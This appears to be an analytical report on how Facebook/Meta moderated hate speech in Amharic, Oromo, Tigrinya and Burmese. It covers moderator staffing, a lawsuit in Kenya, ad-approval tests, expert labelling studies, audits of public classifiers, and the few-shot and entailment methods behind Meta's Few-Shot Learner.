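| Amharic | None in 2020; announced by June 2021 | Native speakers |
| Oromo | None in 2020; announced by June 2021 | Native speakers |
| Somali | Some support by April 2023 | Native speakers |
| Tigrinya | Some support by April 2023 | "Capacity to review" |

Accounts also differ on when reviewers began covering these languages. Sources close to Meta told Crisis Group that the company did not hire moderators familiar with at least two Ethiopian languages until 2022. This contradicts Facebook's statement of June 2021 if the sources meant that nobody covered a second language before 2022, but not if they meant moderators who each read two languages.

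Using the leaked documents, the South African outlet The Continent reported one moderator for roughly every 64,000 Ethiopians, which probably means Ethiopian Facebook users. Rest of World's *Why Facebook keeps failing in Ethiopia* (2021) put the number of users at more than 6 million, so the ratio would imply a little over 90 moderators. Applied to Ethiopia's whole population, it would imply about 2,000. If the ratio does refer to users, Ethiopia had more reviewers per user than Myanmar did in 2018. But in May 2021, when employees discussed measuring how common hate speech was before the election, one wrote that Ethiopia had no coverage "due to lack of human review capacity there". Facebook therefore could not estimate its recall there.

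User reports did not make up for the lack of working classifiers. Of the countries Facebook considered most at risk, Ethiopia had the lowest share of users who finished a report after starting one. Employees blamed confusing menus and a lack of local-language support. Volunteers still provide some of that support for the platforms. One organiser told Chala that she translates platform rules into Amharic and Oromo and shows people how to report posts. Others described rival political groups reporting each other's posts en masse, so a large number of reports may show only that a post has organised opponents.

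Facebook's staff hoped to avoid the language problem with network-based moderation, which looks for suspicious patterns in how accounts behave, regardless of what they write. They considered it especially useful for Ethiopia and Myanmar, where the classifiers were weaker. The method was still experimental, and they did not know whether it worked against hate speech even in the United States. Meta told Rest of World in 2021 that it had not yet used the method to disrupt networks in Ethiopia.

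Facebook did not always act on the violent content it detected. Its employees had identified a network linked to the Fano, an Amhara militia, that was coordinating calls for violence. They recommended removing it, but the company left the accounts up, according to JURIST's *African newspaper ‘The Continent’ reports Facebook failed to contain hate speech*.

In October 2021 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who is fluent in Amharic, reported a post in which an activist with over 120,000 followers urged people to murder their Tigrayan neighbours. Facebook first told her the post broke no rule, then removed it nearly 24 hours after her report. Word-for-word copies stayed up on other pages. A program can find such copies by comparing text, without a model of Amharic.

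### The lawsuit in Kenya

In October 2021, Facebook posts accused Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), Tigray's ruling party. Amnesty International found that the posts included his name, photograph and place of work. On 3 November, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead.

His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in the High Court of Kenya in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser whom other posts had falsely called a TPLF agent, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. They want an apology, about $2.4 billion for victims' funds, changes to the algorithm and equal moderation across languages. Meta replied that it had invested heavily in moderation.

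The court has so far ruled on whether it can hear the case. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, explains that Meta wanted an American court to hear the dispute because the company is not registered in Kenya and Facebook's terms of service specify the United States. The judges kept the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. In the *2nd Petitioners Supporting Affidavit* (Foxglove, 2022), one petitioner swore that staff there moderated content in Amharic, Tigrinya, Oromo and Somali, among other languages.

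The judges also held that the case raised substantial questions about fundamental rights. They scheduled a hearing for 12 November 2026 on Meta's objections to new evidence. As of that date they had not decided whether Facebook amplified the posts or whether the posts led to the killing.

### Fourteen adverts in Amharic

In 2022 Global Witness tested whether Facebook's investment had made a difference, using the method it had tried in Burmese. It ran the test, described in *'Now is the time to kill'*, with the legal organisation Foxglove and the researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen. Dagim collected 12 of the worst examples of Amharic hate speech on Facebook, with equal numbers against the Amhara, Oromo and Tigrayans. The examples, none of which used coded language, included calls to kill or starve people and comparisons of people to animals.

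The testers submitted the 12 texts as adverts, and Facebook approved all of them. After they told Meta, a spokesperson agreed that the adverts broke the rules. A week later the testers submitted two more examples, and Facebook approved both within hours. The testers deleted every advert before it could appear.

If the review had caught one in five adverts like these, the chance of all 14 getting through would have been about 4%, assuming the decisions were independent. This is strong evidence that this stage of review worked poorly. But each advert was a picture of text on a plain background, so Facebook's software had to recognise the Ge'ez letters before any text classifier could judge the words. We can't tell from the test which step failed, or whether a human looked at the adverts.

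Global Witness argues that Facebook must be even worse at detecting hate speech in ordinary posts, since it claims to hold adverts to a stricter standard. There is some reason to doubt this, because users can report ordinary posts but can't see an advert awaiting approval. People had reported all 12 of the original posts in the group's examples, and seven had since disappeared from Facebook, though five were still online. Meta also pointed out that it can review an advert again after publication, but the testers rightly did not wait for that.

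### What seven experts could agree on

Even people who know Ethiopia well often disagree about which posts are harmful. Ali and colleagues at the Distributed AI Research Institute studied this with posts about the Tigray war. They used keyword searches to collect 5.5 million posts from Twitter, now X (Iyer, 2025, *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray*). Over four months, seven experts labelled 340 of them. The experts were activists, journalists and a former content moderator, fluent in Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English (allAfrica, *Social Media Platforms 'Failed to Adequately Moderate Genocidal Content' During Tigray War*).

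After three weeks of training, each expert received up to 55 posts a week, a limit meant to keep the work under an hour and reduce distress. They applied a codebook the researchers had adapted from X's rules on hateful conduct, violent speech, abuse, violent groups and the glorification of violence. They labelled the posts separately, then discussed their disagreements over five rounds of meetings.

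The seven experts at first disagreed on 71% of the 340 posts. After discussion, they still disagreed on 40%, or about 136. A group can disagree this often even when each member labels fairly consistently. For example, if all seven labelled every post, each chose the usual label 84% of the time, and one dissenting label counted as a disagreement, they would disagree on 71% of posts. The codebook also had several rules, so the experts may sometimes have agreed that a post was harmful but disagreed about which rule it broke.

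Outsourcing companies often settle disputes over training labels by majority vote, and 51% of the labels that a vote would have produced differed from those the experts reached by discussion. Discussion can still produce wrong labels, since one person sometimes persuaded the others. But it gave anyone who knew a dialect or a local slur the chance to explain it to colleagues who would otherwise have outvoted them.

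Such knowledge can settle what a writer means by "Woyane". The word means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya, but people in Eritrea and elsewhere in Ethiopia may use it for the TPLF, or for Tigrayans in general. Under rules that protect ethnic groups but not political parties, the verdict depends on which of these the writer meant, as with *ta-yote* in Burmese. The experts also noticed dehumanising words that had emerged during the war and were missing from the codebook. Journalists were better at spotting misinformation, and activists were better at recognising slurs. Even with shared knowledge of the culture, the experts didn't always agree, particularly on whether a post was dehumanising.

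The researchers also interviewed 15 content moderators who had worked for a large platform through an outsourcing company that hired them for their languages. It tested them on public figures and current affairs, which anyone can look up. When it was short of staff, it gave them posts in languages or dialects they did not know. The moderators said that when they voted, the larger ethnic group always won, whether or not it was right. Tigrayans make up about 6% of Ethiopia's population.

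This is a small study of one war on one platform, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. But its 340 posts are about the size of a few-shot tuning dataset. Seven well-qualified people needed four months of part-time work to label them, and they still disagreed on two posts in five. If outsiders label a few hundred posts in an afternoon and all miss the same meanings, their labels will agree more often, but a classifier tuned on those labels will miss the same meanings.

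### Three public classifiers on 838 posts

Nobody outside Meta can test its Amharic and Oromo classifiers directly, so Chala tested three other classifiers that are publicly available or can be built from public data. He selected posts from 2020 to 2025 by activists, influencers and ordinary users on Facebook, X and TikTok. Two people labelled each post, and 838 posts remained after exclusions (470 in Amharic and 368 in Oromo). The non-hateful posts included counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge or correct hate speech.

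Perspective, Google's toxicity tool, supports neither language and rejected every original post, so Chala gave it human translations into English. The second classifier was AfroXLMR, a multilingual model for African languages, which he fine-tuned on Amharic examples from the AfriHate dataset (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025). The third was a version of mBERT that another developer had already fine-tuned on Amharic hate speech.

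| Classifier | Language | Hateful posts missed | Other posts wrongly flagged | F1, hateful class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, on translations | Amharic | 89% | 0 | 0.20 |
| Perspective, on translations | Oromo | 91% | 0 | 0.16 |
| AfroXLMR, tuned on Amharic | Amharic | 36% | 20 of 139 | 0.75 |
| AfroXLMR, tuned on Amharic | Oromo | 83% | 3 of 102 | 0.29 |
| Amharic mBERT | Amharic | 44% | 29 of 139 | 0.68 |

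Translating the posts into English stopped Perspective from rejecting them, but Perspective still could not score 18% of the translations and missed about nine in ten of the hateful posts it did score. The Amharic mBERT had an F1 of 0.92 on data like its training set and 0.68 on Chala's posts. Such a drop is common in out-of-domain tests like this one, where the test material was collected differently from the training data.

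Chala concludes that missed hate speech is the main problem and that wrongful flagging is comparatively rare. The claim about wrongful flagging depends on his sample, in which 71% of the posts are hateful. A program that flagged every Amharic post would have an F1 of 0.83, better than any of the classifiers. The tuned AfroXLMR wrongly flagged 14% of the Amharic posts that were not hateful. At that rate, its precision would fall from 91% in the audit to about 2% on a feed where 0.5% of posts were hateful. The actual drop may be smaller, because everyday posts are probably easier to recognise as harmless than arguments about ethnic politics.

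The classifiers also mistook posts opposing hatred for hate speech. Such counterspeech made up 17 of AfroXLMR's 20 false positives in Amharic and 20 of mBERT's 29. Chala notes that mBERT flagged counterspeech almost as often as it flagged hate. Counterspeech often quotes the insult it condemns, which also misled the "kalar" filter in Myanmar. One volunteer fact-checker told Chala that she sometimes avoids a phrase she needs to discuss because she expects the system to penalize the post.

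Chala masked explicit slurs for ethical reasons, which probably made hateful posts harder to detect, but the posts were also unusually clear-cut, which would have made the test easier. The two labellers agreed almost perfectly on whether posts were hateful, counterspeech or neutral, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That figure leaves out posts that either labeller had called misinformation or ambiguous, and with all six original categories it was 0.79. The classifiers therefore missed many posts that, unlike those in the Tigray study, were easy for people to agree on.

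The most striking result is the drop from Amharic to Oromo. AfriHate has 3,517 Oromo training examples, slightly more than its 3,467 in Amharic, according to *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), so Chala is mistaken in attributing the drop to a lack of Oromo training data in AfriHate. The supplement to *From Detection to Counterspeech* confirms that Chala fine-tuned the model on the Amharic part alone. Its Oromo score therefore measures cross-lingual transfer, which is difficult between these languages because Amharic is a Semitic language in Ge'ez script, while Oromo is Cushitic and uses the Latin alphabet. The model caught only 17% of hateful Oromo posts, and Chala did not test how many it would catch after tuning on the Oromo examples.

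## Meta's Few-Shot Learner, 2021: classifying from a rule and a few examples

In December 2021, two months after the Facebook Papers came out, Meta announced a classifier that could learn a new rule from a few examples, in more than 100 languages. Meta's *Harmful content can evolve quickly* (2021) described labelling as the bottleneck, because the company typically spent several months collecting and labelling thousands or even millions of examples for each new type of harmful post. The new system, Few-Shot Learner (FSL), was meant to take weeks. Neowin's *Meta's new Few-Shot Learner can detect misinformation with fewer or no examples* reported that FSL took about six weeks from training to deployment, compared with up to six months for older systems.

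Meta was mainly concerned with new kinds of harm, such as rumours about a new vaccine. Low-resource languages can lack a classifier entirely because labels are scarce, as Amharic and Oromo did in 2020. If a few dozen examples were enough, a handful of speakers could supply them in days.

### Past violations, a new rule and up to 50 examples

Meta trained FSL in three stages. It started with billions of examples of general language, continued with posts the company had labelled over the years as violating or borderline, and finished with condensed text explaining a new policy. The second stage was meant to let the system apply what it had learned from old rules to new ones. One test concerned posts that come close to inciting violence, such as "Does that guy need all of his teeth?" Few labelled threats mention teeth, so a classifier trained only on them could easily miss this one.

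The second stage probably helped some languages much more than others. Facebook had one Burmese-speaking reviewer in mid-2014, so it can't have built up many Burmese labels in those years. Meta has not published the number of labelled posts in each language.

To judge a post, FSL takes in its text, images and links, information about the policy and, if available, some labelled examples. Developers can use it in three modes:

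| Meta's name for the mode | What developers supply | Do the model's parameters change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | A description of the policy | No |
| Few-shot with demonstration | The description and fewer than 50 examples | No |
| Low-shot with fine-tuning | A "low number" of training examples | Yes |

Only the last of these modes is few-shot tuning. The second is a form of few-shot prompting. Meta did not disclose which mode produced the results it announced.

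FSL did not end large-scale labelling either. A spokesperson told Arab News (*Meta launches new tech to tackle harmful content*, 2021) that the company used the few-shot mode early on to find posts worth labelling, then fed the labelled posts back into the system. This can save labellers a lot of reading. If 0.3% of posts are hateful, a team has to read about 33,000 random posts to find 100 hateful ones. If a rough classifier can pick out posts of which 10% are hateful, the team has to read only about 1,000. But the classifier will mostly pick posts that resemble what it already recognises, so posts containing an unfamiliar slur may never reach the labellers.

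### Turning the label into a sentence

FSL's method comes from *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Facebook that builds on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence supports another. *Myanmar XNLI* (Htet and Dras, 2025) gives an example from a standard English dataset. "You don't have to stay there" supports "You can leave", contradicts "You need to stay in that exact spot!", and neither supports nor contradicts "You can go home if you want to."

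Wang and colleagues turned classification into the same kind of question. To classify the post "People of that religion aren't welcome in our shop," the developer pairs it with the sentence "This is hate speech," and the model estimates whether the post supports that sentence. To tune the model, the developer pairs eight hateful posts and eight harmless ones with the same sentence and labels whether each post supports it.

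An ordinary classifier, like the one for Tigrinya described earlier, calculates its score from the post alone:

z = w·**h**(post) + b

The weights w are new, so they start as random numbers. In the model that Wang and colleagues used, **h** contains 1,024 numbers, and the training program has to learn from 16 posts how much each one should count. The label is only a 0 or a 1, so it gives no information about what the category means. The developer could swap the two before training, and the task should be no harder.

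The entailment version, in simplified form, calculates the score from the pair:

z = w·**h**(post, sentence) + b

Here, earlier training on entailment has already set w so that a high score means the first text supports the second. The sentence also contains the words "hate speech", which appeared in many contexts in the pretraining data. Suppose the post about the shop starts with a score of 0.7 and a post about its opening hours with 0.2, whereas with random weights both might start at about 0.5. The 16 examples only have to sharpen a distinction that the model already makes.

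This approach takes more computation when there are many categories. The developer writes a sentence for each category, and the model evaluates each post against every sentence before choosing the best match. With 20 categories, the model runs 20 times per post instead of once.

### More labels or a better method?

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 18 English tasks, including sentiment, topic and hate speech classification. They first trained the model RoBERTa-large on a large set of English entailment pairs, then tuned it on as few as eight examples per class. For each task, they repeated the tuning with five different sets of examples and averaged the results. With eight examples per class, accuracy on film reviews was 60.5% for ordinary fine-tuning and 90.8% for the entailment method.

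The gain on hate speech was smaller. The test used 3,000 tweets, and always choosing the more common label would have been 66.8% accurate.

| Labelled tweets per class | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sentence pairs, no earlier entailment training | Full entailment method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.0% | 71.2% | 76.6% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| 32 | 88.0% | 90.1% | 88.8% |
| Full training set (3,000 tweets in all) | 94.3% | – | 95.1% |

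With eight tweets per class, rewriting the label as a sentence added only about one point, and the earlier training on entailment added another five. The entailment method's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning fell from 6.6 points with eight tweets per class to 0.8 with 32. Ordinary fine-tuning on 16 tweets per class also beat the entailment method on eight, so labelling another 16 tweets, eight per class, helped more than switching methods, at least in English.

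Accuracy also depended on which tweets were used as examples. With eight per class, the entailment method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across the five sets of examples. A team that labels a single set of 16 posts may do noticeably better or worse than the average, and would need a large test set to find out which.

Wang and colleagues also varied the wording of the label sentence. "This tweet contains offensive words" gave 83.2%, compared with 76.6% for "It is hate speech". But "It is peace and love", which means nearly the opposite, still gave 74.3%. After tuning, the examples had largely overridden the meaning of the sentence, so the model may not learn much from the rule itself. The researchers reported no hate speech results for a rule without examples, which is what FSL's zero-shot mode relies on. "It is hate speech" is also much simpler than a platform's real policy,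 which has exceptions for criticising a state or quoting a slur to condemn it. Meta acknowledged that there was "a long road ahead" before AI could read dozens of pages of policy and determine how to enforce them.

Meta announced gains of up to 55% over rival methods, and 12% on average. In the paper's results, the largest gain over the best rival was on SNLI, itself a test of entailment, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 81.0%, a relative gain of 56%. The relative gain on hate speech was about 8%.

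### English examples, translated tests

For their multilingual experiments, Wang and colleagues replaced RoBERTa with XLM-R and trained it on XNLI, an entailment dataset in 15 languages. They then tuned it on eight English examples per class and tested it on translations of seven of their English test sets, keeping the label sentence in English. In a second version, they added translations of the English examples to the training data.

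| Accuracy | Always choosing the more common label | Ordinary fine-tuning | Entailment method | Entailment method, translated examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven tasks | 55.3% | 61.9% | 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Hate speech | 66.8% | 67.2% | 72.9% | 73.1% |

The impressive average comes mainly from sentiment and opinion tasks. On hate speech, almost nothing learned through ordinary fine-tuning carried over to other languages, and the entailment method scored six points higher than a baseline that always chooses the more common label.

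Although the paper calls this "multilingual few-shot learning", the main experiment used no examples in the tested languages other than English, so it measured cross-lingual transfer. Adding translated examples gained only 0.2 points on hate speech. This doesn't show that examples in the target language are useless, because a translation repeats the content of the English example.

The test sets have the same weakness. Translated English abuse would not test whether a model can interpret "kalar" in Burmese or "Woyane" in Tigrinya. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues, another team at Meta, warned in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models* (2021) that translated tests can make cross-lingual transfer look better than it is.

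Wang and colleagues did not name the languages of their translated tests or give a score for each. According to Htet and Dras, XNLI covers seven European languages (Bulgarian, English, French, German, Greek, Russian and Spanish) and Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. Burmese, Amharic, Oromo and Tigrinya are missing, and Htet and Dras did not publish their Burmese version until 2025. For these four languages, the model would have had to transfer from other languages both the rule and the ability to judge entailment.

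### What Meta published about the working system

The paper tested models that handle only text, while FSL also processes images and links, so the paper's scores do not measure the working system's performance. Meta relied on A/B tests on Facebook and Instagram for that. It compared the prevalence of harmful content, meaning the share of views that went to violating posts, before and after it introduced FSL. Meta reported that the system found posts that older classifiers might miss and helped reduce prevalence, but it gave no results by language.

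The overall prevalence of hate speech can fall even as it rises in a small language. Suppose one language accounts for 0.5% of views, and the prevalence of hate speech in it doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. If prevalence in all other languages falls from 0.050% to 0.040%, overall prevalence still drops from about 0.051% to 0.043%.

Meta also did not publish how much of the improvement was due to FSL. In *Our New AI System to Help Tackle Harmful Content*, it charted falling hate speech prevalence, but credited FSL together with existing classifiers, other technical improvements and changes to News Feed. The spokesperson told Arab News that Meta had so far tested the system on only a few problems and deployed it for selected ones, such as COVID-19 misinformation and hostile speech.

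Meta wrote that it was still "working on additional tests" of classifiers that needed more labelled data, including those for languages with little of it. Meta's figure of more than 100 languages was the number FSL could process, and the company had not yet completed the tests most relevant to Myanmar or Ethiopia.

Meta does not appear to have published the results of those tests. Six weeks after the announcement, Meta (2022) gave a partial list of its investments in AI for moderation, which included XLM-R but not FSL. The company also said that people posted in more than 160 languages, so FSL may have left dozens of them uncovered.

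Meta has since turned to large language models. In 2025 it wrote that these were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. Meta (2026) announced in March that its newer systems could adapt to regional slang and code words. It also reported that they found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. It did not break down any of its results by language or say whether the newer systems built on FSL.

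Meta also promised to deploy a system only after finding its decisions consistently better than those of the company's most experienced reviewers. This standard is sensible but hard to apply in a language for which Meta has few experienced reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram. That figure is also global, and it is a share of all posts rather than of removals. If Meta removed 0.2% of posts and half of those removals were mistakes, wrongful removals would still be only 0.1% of everything posted.

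By November 2026, Meta was reporting that its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Employees told the Guardian that the systems had trouble with nuance, particularly outside English (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Both accounts could be true, since average results across languages can improve while results in some languages remain poor.

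### Does the model already know the language?

A few examples can't teach a model a language. Fifty 15-word posts contain at most 750 different words, and in practice far fewer. The examples can only show which of the meanings the model already recognises break the rule.

*AmericasNLI* (2021) gives an idea of how models perform when they have learned too little of a language. It tested XLM-R on entailment, or whether one sentence supports another, in ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, without training it on entailment in those languages. The results were poor, though better than always giving the most common answer. Methods that relied on translation did better, even though the translation systems were bad, and further pretraining also helped. A model that does this poorly with ordinary sentences is unlikely to do well at judging whether a post supports the statement "This is hate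 speech."

Even in languages with plenty of text, examples do not always help. Lin and colleagues tested few-shot prompting for hate speech in English, Italian, Portuguese, Polish and Spanish, with 1,000 tweets in each, half of them hateful. Most results were only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, and adding four examples usually made them worse. With English instructions, their largest model's accuracy on Italian tweets fell from 60.4% to 50.7%. Given a single example, the models tended to copy its label. These models were far weaker than those of 2026, and the researchers did not tune them, so the result isn't evidence against few-shot tuning. But it does show that a model may be able to process a language without being able to learn a rule from examples in it.

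FSL's promise for low-resource languages therefore depended on the pretrained model already handling the target language well enough for a few examples to steer it. Neither Meta's announcement nor the paper tested this assumption, and independent researchers have since had to examine it.

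## How much a few hundred labelled examples improve detection: experiments since 2022

The year after Meta announced FSL, Röttger, Nozza and colleagues (2022) measured how much additional labelled examples improve a classifier. In *Data-Efficient Strategies for Expanding Hate Speech Detection into Under-Resourced Languages*, they tuned 3,000 models on tweets in Spanish, Portuguese, Italian, Arabic and Hindi. They used 12 sample sizes between 10 and 2,000 tweets and drew ten random samples of each size, because results from a small sample can depend on which tweets it includes.

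For each language, the researchers compared a model pretrained only on that language with XLM-T, a version of the multilingual XLM-R further pretrained on 198 million tweets in over 30 languages. They fine-tuned some copies of XLM-T on 20,000 labelled English items before tuning them on the target language. The English items came from one of three datasets: ordinary tweets, comments from several platforms, or texts that people had written to be hard for classifiers.

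The table gives average macro F1 on other tweets from the same dataset. The third column gives the score a program would get if it never flagged anything, based on each dataset's share of hateful tweets.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Flagging nothing | Single-language model: 20, 200 and 2,000 tweets | XLM-T after English tweets: 20, 200 and 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 41.5% | 0.37 | 0.50, 0.72, 0.84 | 0.59, 0.68, 0.80 |
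| Portuguese | 31.5% | 0.41 | 0.46, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.66, 0.71, 0.73 |
| Italian | 41.8% | 0.37 | 0.40, 0.73, 0.79 | 0.66, 0.73, 0.76 |
| Arabic | 22.5% | 0.44 | 0.48, 0.66, 0.72 | 0.61, 0.68, 0.70 |
| Hindi | 12.3% | 0.47 | 0.47, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.56, 0.59 |

With 20 tweets, the single-language models mostly did little better than flagging nothing. In Italian, the next 180 tweets raised the score by 0.33, and the 1,800 after that raised it by only 0.06. Training on English as well helped most when there were few labelled tweets. At 20 tweets, it raised the Italian score from 0.40 to 0.66, and the adversarial English texts raised the Spanish score from 0.50 to 0.66. By 2,000 tweets, the single-language models did as well as or better than the models also trained on English.

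Hindi is the exception to the claim that a few hundred examples suffice. Without English training, XLM-T scored 0.47 with every training set of up to 300 tweets, the same score as a model that flags nothing. A random sample of 300 Hindi tweets from this dataset contains about 37 hateful ones, too few for the model to begin telling hateful tweets from the rest.

The experiment also used more labels than those in its training samples. Röttger and colleagues trained each model for five passes over the sample and kept the version that did best on a development set, which had 500 labelled tweets for most languages. A team with only 20 labels could not select a version this way. Testing used another 2,000 labels in most languages. The researchers acknowledge that a full estimate of the cost has to include the development and test sets.

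### What doubling the data buys

Röttger and colleagues summarised each curve with a simple rule, in which F is macro F1 and N is the number of labelled tweets:

F = b₀ + b₁ ln(N)

For the single-language Spanish model, b₀ is 0.288 and b₁ is 0.079. At 200 tweets the rule gives 0.288 + 0.079 × 5.30, or about 0.71.

| Spanish tweets | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
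| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Because the rule uses the logarithm of N, every doubling of N adds the same amount, b₁ × ln(2). For this model that is 5.5 points, whether a team goes from 10 tweets to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Gaining one point takes about 13% more data, which is 27 extra tweets for a team that has 200 and 270 for a team that has 2,000.

Training on the adversarial English texts beforehand raises b₀ for Spanish to 0.554 and lowers b₁ to 0.036. The model therefore starts much higher, but each doubling of the Spanish data adds only 2.5 points, so an extra point requires about 32% more data.

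The rule is less reliable at the ends of the curve. b₀ is the predicted score with one example, not with none as the paper treats it, because ln(0) is undefined. At the other end, the rule predicts too much improvement. The last doubling of the Spanish data should have added 5.5 points but added only one. Taken literally, the rule also predicts a perfect score at about 8,000 tweets. Some of the published coefficients also seem to be labelled with the wrong language. Those listed for the single-language Italian model predict 0.60 at 2,000 tweets, which matches the Hindi result rather than the Italian result of 0.79.

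Röttger and colleagues advise teams to label a small batch, measure the result and only then decide whether to label more. They also advise collecting posts in several ways, because the first few hundred tweets in each of their datasets provided most of its useful information.

### From 0.70 to 0.26

All these scores are for tweets collected in the same way as the training data. For an out-of-domain test, Röttger and colleagues used Multilingual HateCheck, which extends the English test suite HateCheck to ten other languages. It has more than 3,500 short written statements about seven groups in each of the five languages here, and about 70% of them are hateful. Each set checks one ability, such as recognising a threat or not flagging a sentence that quotes hate speech to condemn it. A classifier that flags nothing scores 0.23.

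The next table follows the XLM-T models that had first trained on English tweets.

| Language | Tweets from the same dataset: 20, 200 and 2,000 examples | Multilingual HateCheck: 20, 200 and 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.59, 0.68, 0.80 | 0.60, 0.63, 0.64 |
| Portuguese | 0.66, 0.71, 0.73 | 0.57, 0.58, 0.60 |
| Italian | 0.66, 0.73, 0.76 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.54 |
| Arabic | 0.61, 0.68, 0.70 | 0.46, 0.34, 0.26 |
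| Hindi | 0.55, 0.56, 0.59 | 0.39, 0.34, 0.27 |

In Arabic, training on more labelled examples raised the model's score on tweets from the same collection as the training data but sharply lowered its score on HateCheck. With 2,000 examples, the model scored 0.70 on the tweets and 0.26 on HateCheck. If the model had no false positives, a score of 0.26 means it caught only about 3% of the hateful statements. A team that tested it only on tweets from its own collection would have missed this failure.

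Class imbalance is one likely cause. Only 22.5% of the Arabic training tweets were hateful, compared with about 70% of the texts in HateCheck. When hateful texts are rare in training, a classifier can reduce its average penalty by lowering the constant b in its scoring formula, which makes every text less likely to pass the threshold. This works on similar tweets but causes many misses where most texts are hateful. A lower threshold would recover some of them if the model still scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, but macro F1 at a single threshold can't show whether it did.

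A team can also rebalance the training data by leaving out some harmless examples (undersampling) or repeating hateful ones (oversampling). Bigoulaeva, Hangya and colleagues (2022) tested simple versions of both in *Addressing the Challenges of Cross-Lingual Hate Speech Detection* and found them effective.

Röttger and colleagues put more weight on the narrowness of the datasets. The Arabic tweets came from keyword searches about hatred between Islamic sects, and the Hindi ones from trending hashtags about Covid and Indian politics. A model can do well on such tweets by learning a few topics and phrases, which help little in detecting insults aimed at women or disabled people. But Arabic and Hindi had both the narrowest datasets and the smallest shares of hate, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

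English training made the biggest difference on HateCheck. XLM-T models first trained on the adversarial texts scored 0.83 in Spanish with 20 Spanish tweets and 0.80 with 2,000, so the additional Spanish labels didn't help. This result probably overstates the benefit of English training, because the adversarial texts resemble HateCheck's constructed statements more than ordinary tweets do. Even these models' scores fell in Arabic, from 0.60 to 0.31.

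### Entailment against English hate speech

Goldzycher, Preisig and colleagues (2023) repeated these experiments in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Natural Language Inference for Hate Speech Detection* and added the entailment method behind Meta's FSL, using "This text is hate speech" as the label sentence.

Their repetition confirmed the overall pattern, with scores averaging two points lower on the tweets and one point higher on HateCheck. At 200 examples, however, XLM-T without English training scored only 0.52 in Portuguese and 0.55 in Arabic, compared with the 0.67 and 0.69 that Röttger and colleagues had reported. Both teams had averaged ten runs. After training on the adversarial English texts, the two teams' scores on the tweets at 200 examples never differed by more than three points. English training therefore seems to make few-shot tuning more dependable on familiar kinds of text,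 which matters to a team that can train and test only once. On HateCheck, however, the two teams' scores for the same models differed by 15 points in Hindi.

Adding entailment training to XLM-T nearly always worked better than tuning on the target language alone, though the benefit shrank as the number of labels grew. It also helped in Portuguese and Italian, which are not in the multilingual entailment dataset, although the related French and Spanish are. But in the three languages where Goldzycher and colleagues compared the methods directly, training on English hate speech helped more than entailment training in every setting. Using both brought small gains with no labelled examples or with 20, but no gains with more.

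Wang and colleagues, in the Facebook paper, compared entailment only with models that had seen very few hate speech labels in any language. A platform with years of English moderation decisions has many more labels to train on. The second stage of FSL's training, on past violations, may well have contributed more than rewriting labels as sentences did.

Entailment allows a kind of correction that ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Goldzycher and colleagues gave the model extra statements to check against each post, such as one saying that the text is about religion. If the model had labelled a post hateful but found no protected characteristic in it, a rule reversed the label. Other rules dealt with counterspeech and with slurs that people use about themselves. The rules were meant to fix errors that earlier work had identified on HateCheck. They raised scores on HateCheck but mostly lowered them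 on tweets. Goldzycher and colleagues suggest that speakers could write statements naming the groups that need protection in their own country, but they did not test this.

### Learning from several languages at once

Additional labelled examples can also come from languages other than English. *Data-Efficient Hate Speech Detection via Cross-Lingual Nearest Neighbor Retrieval* (2025) describes a method that starts with a small labelled set in the target language, finds the most similar examples in other languages' datasets and adds them to the training data.

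Meta-learning goes further and changes the aim of training. Ordinary fine-tuning looks for parameters that work well on the training data. Meta-learning looks for parameters that work well after a little more training, so that a new language needs few examples. Awal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, built a version called HateMAML. In simplified form, each round has two steps:

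θ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ)

θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θ′)

θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the size of its mistakes, ∇L for the direction in which those mistakes grow fastest, and α and β for the sizes of the two steps. The training program adjusts a temporary copy of the model, θ′, on a small batch of examples. It then measures the copy's mistakes on different examples and changes the original model so that future copies make fewer. HateMAML includes examples from another language or dataset in the second step to imitate moving to an unfamiliar one.

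With no labels in the target language, HateMAML raised XLM-R's average macro F1 from 0.54 to 0.62 across Arabic, Danish, Greek, Turkish, Hindi and German. It used labels from English and one helper language, and the Arabic score ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 depending on the helper. The average uses the best helpers, which a team without a test set could not identify.

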